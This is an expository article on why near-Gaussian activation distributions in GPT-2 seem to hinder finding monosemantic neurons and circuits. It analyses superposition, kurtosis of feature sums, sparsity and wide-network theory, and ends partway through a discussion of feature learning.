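# Near-Gaussian activations and the identification of single-concept neurons and circuits

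## The observation and the problem it raises

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To make each prediction, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Mechanistic interpretability researchers use these activations, and the weights that produce them, to try to work out how the model arrives at its output. They look for parts with a recognisable job, such as a neuron that responds to one concept, or a few connected neurons that carry out one step of a calculation. In January 2023, Beren Millidge and Eric Winsor of the AI safety company Conjecture pointed out that activations have a nearly Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which seemed to count against finding such parts.

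Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) plots the activations, weights and gradients of GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. Two histograms show values in GPT-2 Medium's residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each token, just after the first attention block and at layer 10. Both look close to a bell curve, apart from a few extreme outliers. Millidge and Winsor attribute this shape to the central limit theorem, since each value is a sum of many small contributions. They wrote that one might "naively expect" such strong mixing to make it hard to identify monosemantic neurons and circuits, which each represent one concept, or even low-degree polysemantic ones, which each represent a few.

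That is a single sentence in a long post, and Millidge and Winsor did not test it. They did not examine individual neurons for meaning or search for circuits. Their stated purpose was to highlight unexplained facts, and in the sentence just before this one they admit that it is unclear how the network preserves detailed information despite the mixing. They had in mind theoretical networks of infinite width, where mixing destroys the information. So the claim is a puzzle, and the word "naively" allows that the inference may fail. They also gave no numerical measure of how well the histograms fit a Gaussian, and a follow-up post, *Beyond Gaussian*, found heavier tails than a Gaussian has.

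The puzzle was related to a known difficulty. Four months earlier, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had remarked in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons with one clear meaning seem rare in large language models.

### Layers, the residual stream and neurons

GPT-2, like nearly all large language models, is a transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in a way that most later work has adopted. The model first looks up a vector for each token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. For example, at the word "it" in a story about a dog, attention can bring in information from the word "dog". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token's vector separately. Both parts read the vector through a linear map and add their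 result back to it. So at any depth, the vector is the sum of the original lookup and everything that earlier layers have added. This sum is called the residual stream.

*Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) reports that GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers and a residual stream with 1,024 coordinates, each holding one number per token. A histogram of the residual stream at one layer over a 1,000-token passage therefore pools about a million values.

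Neurons are something else. They sit inside the MLP, 4,096 to a layer in GPT-2 Medium and 98,304 in all. In the form that *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) sets out, the activation of neuron $j$ is

$$a_j = \phi(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j)$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual-stream vector after normalisation, $\mathbf{w}_j$ the neuron's input weights, $b_j$ a constant and $\phi$ a fixed nonlinear function. GPT-2 uses a function (GELU) that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero. Take a three-number stream $(2, -1, 0.5)$, weights $(1, 1, 2)$ and a constant of $-1$. The weighted sum comes to 1 and the neuron's activation is 0.84. If the first coordinate drops to 0, the sum falls to $-1$ and the activation to $-0.16$. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a set of output weights and adds the product to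 the stream.

The architecture singles out individual neurons but not individual coordinates of the residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper, one can rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get a model with the same behaviour but different coordinates. Nothing in the architecture therefore makes coordinate 17 more meaningful than any other direction in the space. Neurons can't be rotated this way, because the nonlinearity $\phi$ acts on each one separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* accordingly reserves the word "neuron" for axes that the architecture singles out in this way, which together form a privileged basis. The 2023 post uses the word more loosely, referring to "neuron firing rates" while plotting coordinates, so its evidence is about coordinates even though the problem it raises is mostly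 about neurons.

### Features, polysemantic neurons and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that a passage is in French or that a word is a surname. No definition is universally accepted, and Elhage and colleagues consider three in *Toy Models of Superposition* without firmly committing to any. Researchers usually model each feature as having a direction in activation space. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths $f_1$ and $f_2$, the activation vector is $f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2$, where $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ are their directions. In the standard example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", as expected if gender and royalty each have a direction.

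This model of features has exceptions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found features laid out in a circle. When they moved a language model's internal state around the circle, its answers to modular-addition problems (sums that wrap round, as on a clock face) changed predictably.

A neuron is monosemantic if a single feature determines whether it activates strongly, and polysemantic if several unrelated features can do so. The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* explains how to check whether such a neuron is detecting something that cats and cars share, such as sleekness. A sleekness detector should also respond to snakes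 and ferrets, but in experiments on neurons like this one, only cats and cars activated them.

The degree of polysemanticity, $k$, is the number of features to which a neuron or direction responds strongly. For the cat-and-car neuron, $k$ is 3, or 2 if cat faces and cat legs count as one feature. Any reported average of $k$ therefore depends on how finely one divides features. "Low-degree" here means that $k$ is small, only a few features.

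A circuit is a small set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable part of the computation. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by looking for wheels in the lower part of its receptive field and car windows in the upper part. The wheel detectors, the window detectors, the car neuron and the weights between them make up a circuit. A circuit can apparently have a clear function even if not every neuron in it does. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) traces how GPT-2 completes a span of years so that the end year is later than the start year. In one MLP in that circuit, none of the 3,072 neurons computes "greater than" by itself. Each raises the scores of some years and lowers those of others, and the ten most important neurons, added together, partly reproduce the comparison.

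Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Olah and colleagues saw an example one layer after the car neuron, where the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, so the two features can usually still be distinguished in later layers.

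Suppose five features are represented in two dimensions by five directions spaced evenly round a circle. One feature is on at strength 1, and we read each feature by measuring how far the vector extends along its direction. The active feature reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read $-0.81$. The last four readings are false, because those features are absent, and such errors are called interference. If the features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, two of them are rarely on at once, and a threshold a little above 0.31 removes the errors. For *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. A network given dense features kept only the two most important, while networks given sparse features stored more than two.

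Polysemanticity does not prove superposition, though. For example, two features in a layer of two neurons can each lie at 45 degrees to both axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, but there are no more features than dimensions, and a rotation would separate them.

### Bell curves and tails

The mean and standard deviation completely determine a Gaussian distribution. About 68% of values fall within one standard deviation of the mean and 99.7% within three. The central limit theorem explains why Gaussians are so common. It says that the sum of many independent quantities, none of which dominates, is approximately Gaussian, almost regardless of how each quantity is distributed. For example, the total of ten dice has a roughly bell-shaped distribution, even though each die is equally likely to land on any of its six faces.

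The conditions of the central limit theorem matter. *Power laws in NNs* notes that a similar theorem applies to quantities with power-law tails, where enormous values are rare but not negligible, and that their sums can settle into a heavy-tailed shape rather than a Gaussian.

To say how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian in its tails, researchers often use excess kurtosis:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

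Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The fourth power gives rare, extreme values a lot of weight, and subtracting 3 sets the Gaussian's score to 0. Some papers, including *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023), leave out the subtraction, so a Gaussian scores 3. One die has an excess kurtosis of about $-1.3$, and the total of ten dice has about $-0.13$. A feature that equals 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest scores about 95. An isolated sparse feature is therefore far from Gaussian, which is why a bell-shaped histogram suggests that many things have been added together. However, distributions that are not Gaussian can also score 0.

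### Why researchers want units with one meaning

The weights between neurons are the closest thing a network has to readable source code. If one neuron detects wheels, another detects cars, and a large positive weight connects them, the obvious reading is that wheels are evidence for cars. This reading depends on each neuron having one meaning. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 relations between features. Some of these relations may matter to the computation, while others are side effects that do little harm or are cancelled elsewhere in the network, and we can't tell which are which from the weight alone.

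If each neuron has $k$ meanings, a connection between two neurons has $k^2$ possible readings and a chain of three has $k^3$. The chain has 125 readings when $k$ is 5 but only 8 when $k$ is 2, which is few enough for a person to go through. This is presumably why Millidge and Winsor mention low-degree polysemantic neurons, which are the fallback if pure ones do not exist. Without either kind, there would be very little to work with at the level of neurons.

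The units could be directions rather than neurons, provided someone can find them. *Toy Models of Superposition* argues more generally that to reason about a network without holding all of it in our heads, we need it to break into parts, and we need to be able to identify the individual features.

### What "hard to identify" can mean

The phrase covers several quite different predicaments.

The data may not determine the answer. In the rotation argument, for example, researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone which coordinates a model "really" uses, because infinitely many choices produce the same behaviour. More data of the same kind would not help, but a different kind might, so the difficulty always depends on what the researcher looks at. A researcher with only a table of activations is worse off than one who also has the weights.

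Alternatively, the data may determine the answer, but finding it takes too much computation. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, according to AISafety.info, so nobody can inspect them one at a time. Rare features add to the difficulty because a feature that occurs on one token in a million takes about a billion tokens to appear a thousand times. More computing power or a better search method can solve this kind of problem, but not the previous kind.

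Researchers can also locate a unit without being able to say what it does. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes 27 neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small as a routing program that controls whether the layer intervenes in a prediction, and leaves about 3,040 others unexplained. These are easy to locate but lack a description, either because the neuron is the wrong unit or because nobody has yet thought of the right concept. Olah and colleagues encountered the second problem with some InceptionV1 neurons, which baffled them at first. The neurons turned out to respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a useful cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background.

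Millidge and Winsor did not specify which of these they meant. Their remark about mixing destroying information suggests that the answers are undetermined or, more strongly, that the network itself can no longer distinguish its concepts. The stronger version cannot be right as it stands, because GPT-2 uses detailed information about its input to predict the next token. The information may still survive in a form that the network can use easily but an observer cannot easily read, and this is the possibility worth testing.

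The worry holds only if activations are Gaussian in the relevant sense and Gaussian activations conceal concepts. The 2023 histograms offer only partial evidence about the first premise and none about the second, because they pool all the coordinates. Suppose one coordinate out of 1,024 took just two values, one for French text and one for everything else. It would supply about 0.1% of the entries, and the histogram would look the same without it. The plots also leave out the MLP neurons, each of which computes its own weighted sum of the residual stream and applies a nonlinearity to it.

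The second premise is about inference, and a histogram cannot establish it. The shape alone reveals little, because a bell curve has no second peak that would indicate a concept. But a researcher normally also knows which token produced each value. If the top 1% of a neuron's activations all came from French text, the neuron would be easy to label no matter how smooth its histogram was.

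## How summing many features makes an activation look Gaussian

Any single value inside a transformer, whether a coordinate of the residual stream or the weighted sum going into a neuron, is a mixture of the features present on the current token. If feature $i$ has strength $s_i$ and enters the mixture with weight $w_i$, the value is

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i s_i$$

The central limit theorem implies that $a$ approaches a Gaussian as $N$ grows. But a real model has a finite number of features, most of them absent on any given token, so we need to know how far the sum is from Gaussian. We can measure this with excess kurtosis, which has a short formula.

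### The kurtosis of a sum

Start with two independent quantities $x$ and $y$, both with mean 0. Expand $(x+y)^4$ and take the average. Terms such as $x^3y$ average to 0, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[(x+y)^4] = \mathbb{E}[x^4] + 6\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]\,\mathbb{E}[y^2] + \mathbb{E}[y^4]$$

Subtracting three times the squared variance of the sum cancels the middle term and leaves $\mathbb{E}[x^4] - 3\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]^2$ plus the same expression for $y$. This expression is the fourth cumulant. The cumulants of a distribution are a sequence of numbers that begins with its mean and variance. Each cumulant of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their individual cumulants, which *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows for the whole sequence at once. For a Gaussian, every cumulant after the variance is zero.

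Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance. So a feature with variance $\sigma_i^2$ and excess kurtosis $\kappa_i$ has a fourth cumulant of $\kappa_i\sigma_i^4$. Giving it a weight $w_i$ multiplies its variance by $w_i^2$ and its fourth cumulant by $w_i^4$. Adding up all the features gives

$$\kappa_a = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4\sigma_i^4\kappa_i}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2\right)^2}$$

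If all $N$ terms are alike, the numerator grows as $N$ and the denominator as $N^2$, so the excess kurtosis is $\kappa/N$. For example, the total of ten dice has a tenth of the excess kurtosis of one die. According to *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning* (2024), the $r$-th cumulant of a sum rescaled to constant variance falls as $1/N^{r/2-1}$. The third cumulant, which measures lopsidedness, therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, more slowly than the excess kurtosis.

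If feature $i$ contributes a fraction $v_i$ of the variance of $a$, the formula becomes $\kappa_a = \sum_i v_i^2\kappa_i$. A feature that contributes 1% of the variance therefore adds only 0.01% of its own excess kurtosis to that of $a$.

How much excess kurtosis remains in the sum depends on how evenly the weights are spread. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) prove that it equals $\kappa\sum_i w_i^4$ when all the inputs have variance 1 and the same excess kurtosis $\kappa$, and the squared weights add up to 1. The sum $\sum_i w_i^4$ is $1/N$ when the weights are equal and 1 when only one weight is nonzero. For weights drawn at random from a Gaussian it is about $3/N$, because the average fourth power of a Gaussian variable is three times its squared variance. Random weights therefore leave about three times as much excess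 kurtosis as equal weights, as if only a third of the features were in the sum.

### What the formula assumes

A dominant feature does not invalidate the formula, but it does prevent the sum from becoming Gaussian. If one feature supplies half of the variance, a quarter of its excess kurtosis survives however many others join in. Residual connections create this situation all the time. In the model that Ji and colleagues analyse, the old value of a coordinate keeps its full weight, while the part that a layer adds to it is spread over all the coordinates. Suppose the added part has half the variance of the old value. The old value then supplies two thirds of the new variance, and by the rule of shares it keeps four ninths of its excess kurtosis. (What happens when many layers do this in succession is a separate matter.)

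The formula requires each feature to have a finite fourth moment, which rules out the most extreme power-law tails. It also requires the features to be independent, not just uncorrelated, because the cancellation above relied on the average of $x^2y^2$ being the product of the averages of $x^2$ and $y^2$. For example, two features that are always present on the same tokens but with unrelated signs can be uncorrelated and still not meet this condition. *Neural Network Field Theories* (2023) makes the same point about the theorem itself, which depends on independence as much as on large $N$.

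One reason to sum over features rather than neurons or coordinates is that features come closer to being independent, at least if the decomposition into features is good, though they are not fully independent either. Two neurons that both respond to French text rise and fall together, so counting them as independent contributions would make the sum look more Gaussian than it is. Ji and colleagues apply the formula to coordinates, but they describe independence as an approximation and call their results idealised.

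### Sparse features and L0

A convenient model of a sparse feature sets its strength to 0 with probability $1-p$ and otherwise draws it from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli–Gaussian variable. *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) treats it as a prototype for sparse data because a single parameter, $p$, controls how sparse it is.

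Its variance is $p$, and its average fourth power is $3p$. The excess kurtosis is therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{3p}{p^2} - 3 = \frac{3(1-p)}{p}$$

A feature that is active with probability $p$ has excess kurtosis $3(1-p)/p$, so rarer features are further from Gaussian. Adding up $N$ such features with equal weights divides the excess kurtosis by $N$, which gives $3(1-p)/(Np)$. Since $Np$ is the average number of features active on one token, or L0, the excess kurtosis of the sum is about $3/\text{L0}$ for small $p$. With random Gaussian weights, it is about $9/\text{L0}$.

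So the total number of features doesn't by itself determine how Gaussian the activations look. If a model had a hundred times as many features, each a hundred times rarer, its activations would look just as Gaussian, because the sum would have more terms but each term would be correspondingly further from Gaussian.

As an example for the rest of this section, suppose a model has $N = 16{,}384$ features, each active with probability $p = 0.005$, so L0 is about 82. Each feature has a random direction in a space of $d = 768$ dimensions, the width of the residual stream in GPT-2 Small. These numbers are illustrative, and everything computed from them describes this hypothetical model, not a trained network.

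Each feature alone has an excess kurtosis of 597, while an equal-weight sum of all of them has 0.036. The value along a direction $\mathbf{u}$ is the projection of the activation vector onto $\mathbf{u}$, so the weight of feature $i$ is $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$, the overlap between the two directions. Overlaps between random unit vectors are close to Gaussian, with a variance of $1/d$. The weights for a random direction are therefore nearly Gaussian, and the value along it has an excess kurtosis of about 0.11. The total of ten dice has an excess kurtosis of about the same size, but negative. Since the feature directions are random, each coordinate also counts as a random direction, and a histogram of its values would look bell-shaped.

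There is another way to see why L0 matters. On a token with exactly $K$ active features, the equal-weight sum adds $K$ Gaussian variables, so it is exactly Gaussian with variance $K$. The only thing that keeps the sum from being Gaussian over the whole text is that $K$ varies from token to token, which mixes wide bell curves with narrow ones. When the variance $V$ itself varies like this, the mixture has an excess kurtosis of $3\,\mathrm{Var}(V)/\mathbb{E}[V]^2$. In the example, $K$ has a mean of 82 and a standard deviation of 9, and the formula again gives 0.036. (It also applies to a histogram that pools coordinates with different variances. Each could be perfectly Gaussian and the pooled histogram would still have heavier tails.)

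Correlations between features affect the excess kurtosis by changing how much $K$ varies. Suppose half of all tokens have about 123 active features and the other half have about 41. L0 is still 82, but the excess kurtosis of the equal-weight sum rises from 0.036 to about 0.8, and adding more features of the same sort will not bring it below 0.75. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues consider a milder form of dependence, in which features come in bundles that are present or absent together, as fur, ears and eyes might be in pictures of animals. If the features in the example came in bundles of ten, the excess kurtosis would be ten times higher, at 0.36, because it would depend on the number of active bundles. They also consider sets in which only one feature can be active at a time, which have the opposite effect because they make $K$ steadier. With sets of 200 features,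 exactly one of which is always on, $K$ would hardly vary and the equal-weight sum would be almost exactly Gaussian.

The 3 in $3/\text{L0}$ comes from assuming that active features have Gaussian strengths. The figure is about $1/\text{L0}$ if an active feature always has the same strength, about $1.8/\text{L0}$ if strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as Elhage and colleagues assume, and about $6/\text{L0}$ if strengths are exponentially distributed. These choices don't change the conclusion much when dozens of features are active at once.

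### How fast low-degree directions sink

A bell-shaped histogram is a concern for interpretation only along directions that mean something, and nobody expects a random direction to mean anything. Along the direction $\mathbf{d}_1$ of a single feature, the value is the strength of feature 1 plus interference from the other 16,383 features, each with a small random weight.

Even along feature 1's own direction, most of the variance is interference from the other features. Feature 1 contributes a variance of $p = 0.005$ and the others contribute about $Np/d$, or 0.107, so feature 1 supplies only 4.5% of the total. By the rule of shares, it adds $0.045^2 \times 597$, or about 1.2, to the excess kurtosis, and the interference adds 0.1. The total is 1.3, compared with 597 for the feature alone.

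The tokens on which the feature is active still tend to stand out, because an active feature has a typical strength of 1 and the interference has a standard deviation of 0.33. A neuron with a threshold can use this difference to detect the feature. But the feature is active on only one token in 200, so a histogram of all the tokens mostly shows interference.

Now take a polysemantic direction, the sum of $k$ feature directions:

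$$\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + \mathbf{d}_k$$

Each of the $k$ chosen features has a weight of about 1. The weight of any other feature is the sum of $k$ small overlaps. It has a variance of $k/d$, and its average fourth power is $3k^2/d^2$. Write $c = 3p(1-p)$ for the fourth cumulant of one feature. The value along $\mathbf{u}$ then has variance

$$kp + Np\cdot\frac{k}{d} = k\left(p + \frac{Np}{d}\right)$$

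and fourth cumulant

$$kc + Nc\cdot\frac{3k^2}{d^2}$$

Dividing the second by the square of the first gives the excess kurtosis:

$$\kappa(k) = \frac{kc + 3k^2Nc/d^2}{k^2\,(p + Np/d)^2}$$

With the example's numbers, this is roughly $1.2/k + 0.1$, where the first term comes from the chosen features and the second from interference. The table shows the results.

| Degree $k$ | From the chosen features | From interference | Excess kurtosis | Relative to a random direction |
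|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 1.3 | 12 times |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 6 times |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 3 times |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 2 times |
| Random direction | – | – | 0.11 | – |

The formula ignores the small overlaps among the chosen directions. Including them would add less than 0.01 even at $k = 10$, though they would matter if $k$ were comparable to $d$.

This makes precise the worry that Millidge and Winsor expressed. Activations along a direction with a single meaning are already close to Gaussian, and each further meaning brings them closer to those along a direction with no meaning. The features that give the direction its meaning and the interference from other features contribute equally to the excess kurtosis when the number of meanings is $k = d^2/(3N)$, which is 12 here. Beyond that, interference contributes more. The low-degree units that were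 supposed to be the fallback are affected almost immediately, since going from one meaning to two removes nearly half of the excess kurtosis.

Still, one could detect the difference between 0.22 and 0.11 with enough data. An estimate of excess kurtosis from $n$ independent, nearly Gaussian values has a standard error of about $\sqrt{24/n}$. With 1,000 tokens the standard error is 0.15, so a ten-feature direction would be indistinguishable from a random one. With 100,000 tokens it is 0.015, and the two are easy to tell apart. In this model, then, mixing preserves the distinction but increases the data needed to detect it. A researcher would also have to know which directions to test.

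The degree $k$ is a cruder measure than the table suggests, because real polysemantic units seldom weight their features equally. Suppose a direction puts three times as much weight on one feature as on another. The first then supplies 90% of the pair's variance, and the pair's contribution to the excess kurtosis is 82% of what the first would have alone, compared with 50% for equal weights. A direction with one strong meaning and a few weak ones therefore behaves more like a monosemantic direction than its degree implies.

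There is some evidence of similar dilution in the weights of real models. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) calculated how much each neuron's output weights raise or lower the score of every token in the vocabulary, then took the kurtosis of those scores. These values are not comparable with the table because they are calculated over the vocabulary rather than over the tokens of a text. The median neuron among those that earlier researchers had found to encode single concepts had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly sampled neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. Avrahamy and colleagues suggest that low-kurtosis polysemantic neurons may be combinations of several high-kurtosis directions, which would fit the arithmetic above, though their comparison does not prove it.

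### When the worry weakens

The results depend heavily on how crowded the space is, so the next table repeats the example's calculation for other values. The last row is a case without superposition, in which 768 features have 768 perpendicular directions and do not interfere with one another.

| Features $N$ | L0 | Dimensions $d$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
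| 16,384 | 82 | 768 | 1.3 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 16,384 | 8 | 768 | 13 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 16,384 | 819 | 768 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16,384 | 82 | 4,096 | 24 | 12 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.11 |
| 87,381 | 437 | 4,096 | 1.2 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 768 | 4 | 768 | 597 | 299 | 119 | 60 | 2.3 |

Making the features ten times rarer raises every entry about tenfold. The ratio between a feature direction and a random one does not change, but the gap is larger in absolute terms and takes less data to detect. Coordinates also look less Gaussian, which would weaken the observation that started the worry. The worry is most serious with ten times as many features active at once, when even a monosemantic direction has an excess kurtosis of only 0.12.

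Widening the space to 4,096 dimensions with the same features raises a monosemantic direction to 24, because each of the other features now overlaps with it much less, but leaves a random direction at 0.11. The shape of the coordinates depends on L0, while the shape along a feature's own direction also depends on how many features share each dimension. A histogram of coordinates would therefore look the same in the first and fourth rows, even though the monosemantic directions differ by a factor of 18. I think the formula's most important consequence for the 2023 histograms is that a near-Gaussian residual stream can have feature directions that are far from Gaussian.

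However, larger models may use the extra dimensions to store more features. In the fifth row, the number of features grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and the excess kurtosis of a monosemantic direction falls back to 1.2. That is still about 60 times the level of a random direction, a larger ratio than before, because random directions become even more Gaussian with 437 features active at once. The last row shows how much of the problem is due to superposition. When features do not interfere, a direction with ten meanings still has an excess kurtosis of 60, against 2.3 for a random direction. Zhai and colleagues study this setting, in which there are no more features than dimensions.

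The assumption of random directions also matters. The example reads each feature along the same direction that the model uses to write it, but *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two directions can be almost perpendicular, and that different features can even have nearly the same writing direction. The reading and writing directions are guaranteed to roughly agree, and different features to be nearly perpendicular to each other, only when the reading and writing vectors both have lengths close to 1, as they do in the example.

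Finally, real features differ in strength. Suppose one feature in the original example is three times as strong as the others when active. Its variance is nine times as large, so it supplies 30% of the variance along its own direction instead of 4.5%, and the excess kurtosis there rises from 1.3 to about 53. A feature at half the usual strength supplies about 1% of the variance along its direction, and the excess kurtosis there is about 0.19, lower than that of a ten-feature direction in the first table.

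## How mixing develops over layers and during training

The formulas above describe a single weighted sum with known weights, but a transformer has dozens of layers, and its weights come from training. Mixing might therefore get stronger with depth, or training might undo it. Millidge and Winsor had the first possibility in mind when they compared GPT-2 with infinitely wide networks, which they wrote cannot pass information between layers. Their comparison combines several results about wide networks, most of which don't support it.

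### Infinitely wide networks

Take an untrained network with $n$ hidden neurons and one output:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\,\phi(\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

If all the weights are drawn independently at random with mean 0, the output for a fixed input $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum of $n$ independent terms, so its distribution over repeated draws of the weights approaches a Gaussian as $n$ grows. Radford Neal proved this in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996) and also showed that the outputs for several inputs are jointly Gaussian. The infinitely wide network is therefore a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs follow a multivariate Gaussian. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) extended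 the result to networks with many layers.

A Gaussian process with mean 0 is completely determined by its covariance, or kernel, $K(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}')$. The kernel measures how similar the network's responses to two inputs are. Leaving out the constants $b_j$, each layer's kernel follows from the previous one:

$$K_{\ell+1}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}') = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(v)\big]$$

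Here $u$ and $v$ are Gaussian variables with the variances and covariance that $K_\ell$ assigns to the two inputs, and $\sigma_w^2$ sets the scale of the weights.

In this theorem the weights are random and the input is fixed, whereas the GPT-2 histograms use one fixed set of weights and vary the tokens and coordinates. Suppose a very wide untrained layer receives only two inputs, one French and one English. Each neuron's weighted sum has a variance of 1 for either input, and the two sums have a correlation of 0.2. One neuron might get 1.1 for the French input and $-0.4$ for the English one. Its histogram would have two spikes, and it would be a perfect language detector for these inputs. Yet a histogram that pools a million such neurons would be an almost perfect bell curve, because the values are independent Gaussian draws from one neuron to the next. The theorem therefore explains why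 a pooled histogram of an untrained network is Gaussian, but it does not determine the shape of a single neuron's histogram over a text.

Nor does the theorem imply that information disappears, because the kernel still depends on the inputs. In a wide layer, the average product of two inputs' activations, taken over all the neurons, settles at the value given by the kernel, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. So the wider the layer, the more reliably it encodes how similar two inputs are. How much of the difference between them survives depends on the nonlinearity. ReLU, a simpler relative of GELU, sets negative numbers to 0 and leaves positive ones alone. If we scale the weights to keep the variance constant, one ReLU layer changes the correlation $c$ between two inputs to

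$$c' = \frac{\sqrt{1-c^2} + c\,(\pi - \arccos c)}{\pi}$$

Two inputs that start at right angles have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.87 after ten and 0.96 after 24, when the angle between them is 16 degrees. Depth rather than width makes the inputs more alike, but a later layer could still separate them. They merge only in the limit of infinite depth. Transformers without residual connections have a similar problem, which Ji and colleagues call rank collapse. As depth increases, the vectors for different tokens all come to point in the same direction.

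Infinitely wide networks can lack feature learning. The 2023 post refers specifically to the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in a 2018 paper of that name. They showed that with the scaling used above, training an infinitely wide network moves each weight so little that the hidden neurons' activations do not change. The output still changes because many tiny changes add up. The network learns to combine the random features it started with but forms no new ones.

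This distinction matters more for interpretability research than for how the network functions. A researcher could decode from such a layer whether the text is French, but training would never turn any neuron into a French detector. If trained language models behaved this way, the worry about monosemantic neurons would be justified, even though mixing had not destroyed any information.

### Finite width and feature learning

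Real networks have finite width, so their activations are not exactly Gaussian even before training. Ji and colleagues calculate that one layer with random Gaussian weights, fed $d$ independent Gaussian inputs, produces an excess kurtosis of $6/d$. The cause is that a random matrix does not preserve lengths exactly, so some vectors come out longer than others. For a stack of $L$ such layers without nonlinearities, repeating the calculation gives

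$$3\left[\left(1+\frac{2}{d}\right)^L - 1\right] \approx \frac{6L}{d}$$

With the dimensions of GPT-2 Medium, 24 layers and a width of 1,024, this comes to 0.14.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, with Hanin, 2022) also centres on the ratio of depth to width, $L/d$. They treat the infinitely wide network as a first approximation and calculate corrections in powers of this ratio. When the ratio is close to 0, the network behaves like an infinitely wide one and learns almost no features. When it is large, the network's behaviour varies so much between random initializations that training becomes unreliable. They argue that good networks have a small but nonzero ratio, which allows nearly Gaussian activations and feature learning to coexist. GPT-2 Medium's ratio is 0.023, but their theory mostly concerns plain MLPs, so this is only suggestive.

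In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2021), Yang and Hu show that even infinitely wide networks can learn features. They studied a family of rules for scaling a network's initial weights and learning rates as it gets wider, and proved that every well-behaved limit either learns features or reduces to a fixed kernel, such as the neural tangent kernel. Under another rule, called the maximal update parametrisation, the hidden activations keep changing during training however wide the network is. They tested both limits on word2vec, a method for learning word vectors. In the neural tangent kernel limit, the word vectors stayed essentially random, but in the feature-learning limit, the names of US cities separated from those of US states.

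The reason is that learned weights don't add things up in the way that random weights do. Suppose a network takes one training step on an input whose activations are $h_i$. The step changes the weights into a neuron in proportion to those activations. When a new input with activations $h'_i$ arrives, the change contributes an amount proportional to

$$\sum_i h_i\,h'_i$$

The terms have random signs and mostly cancel if the new input is unrelated to the old one, but most are positive if the two are similar. With 1,024 coordinates of size 1, random signs give a sum of about 32 in magnitude, while perfect agreement gives 1,024. The central limit theorem describes the sum well when the inputs are unrelated. But training creates weights that agree with particular inputs, so a neuron's response to those inputs can be much larger than the background from mixing.

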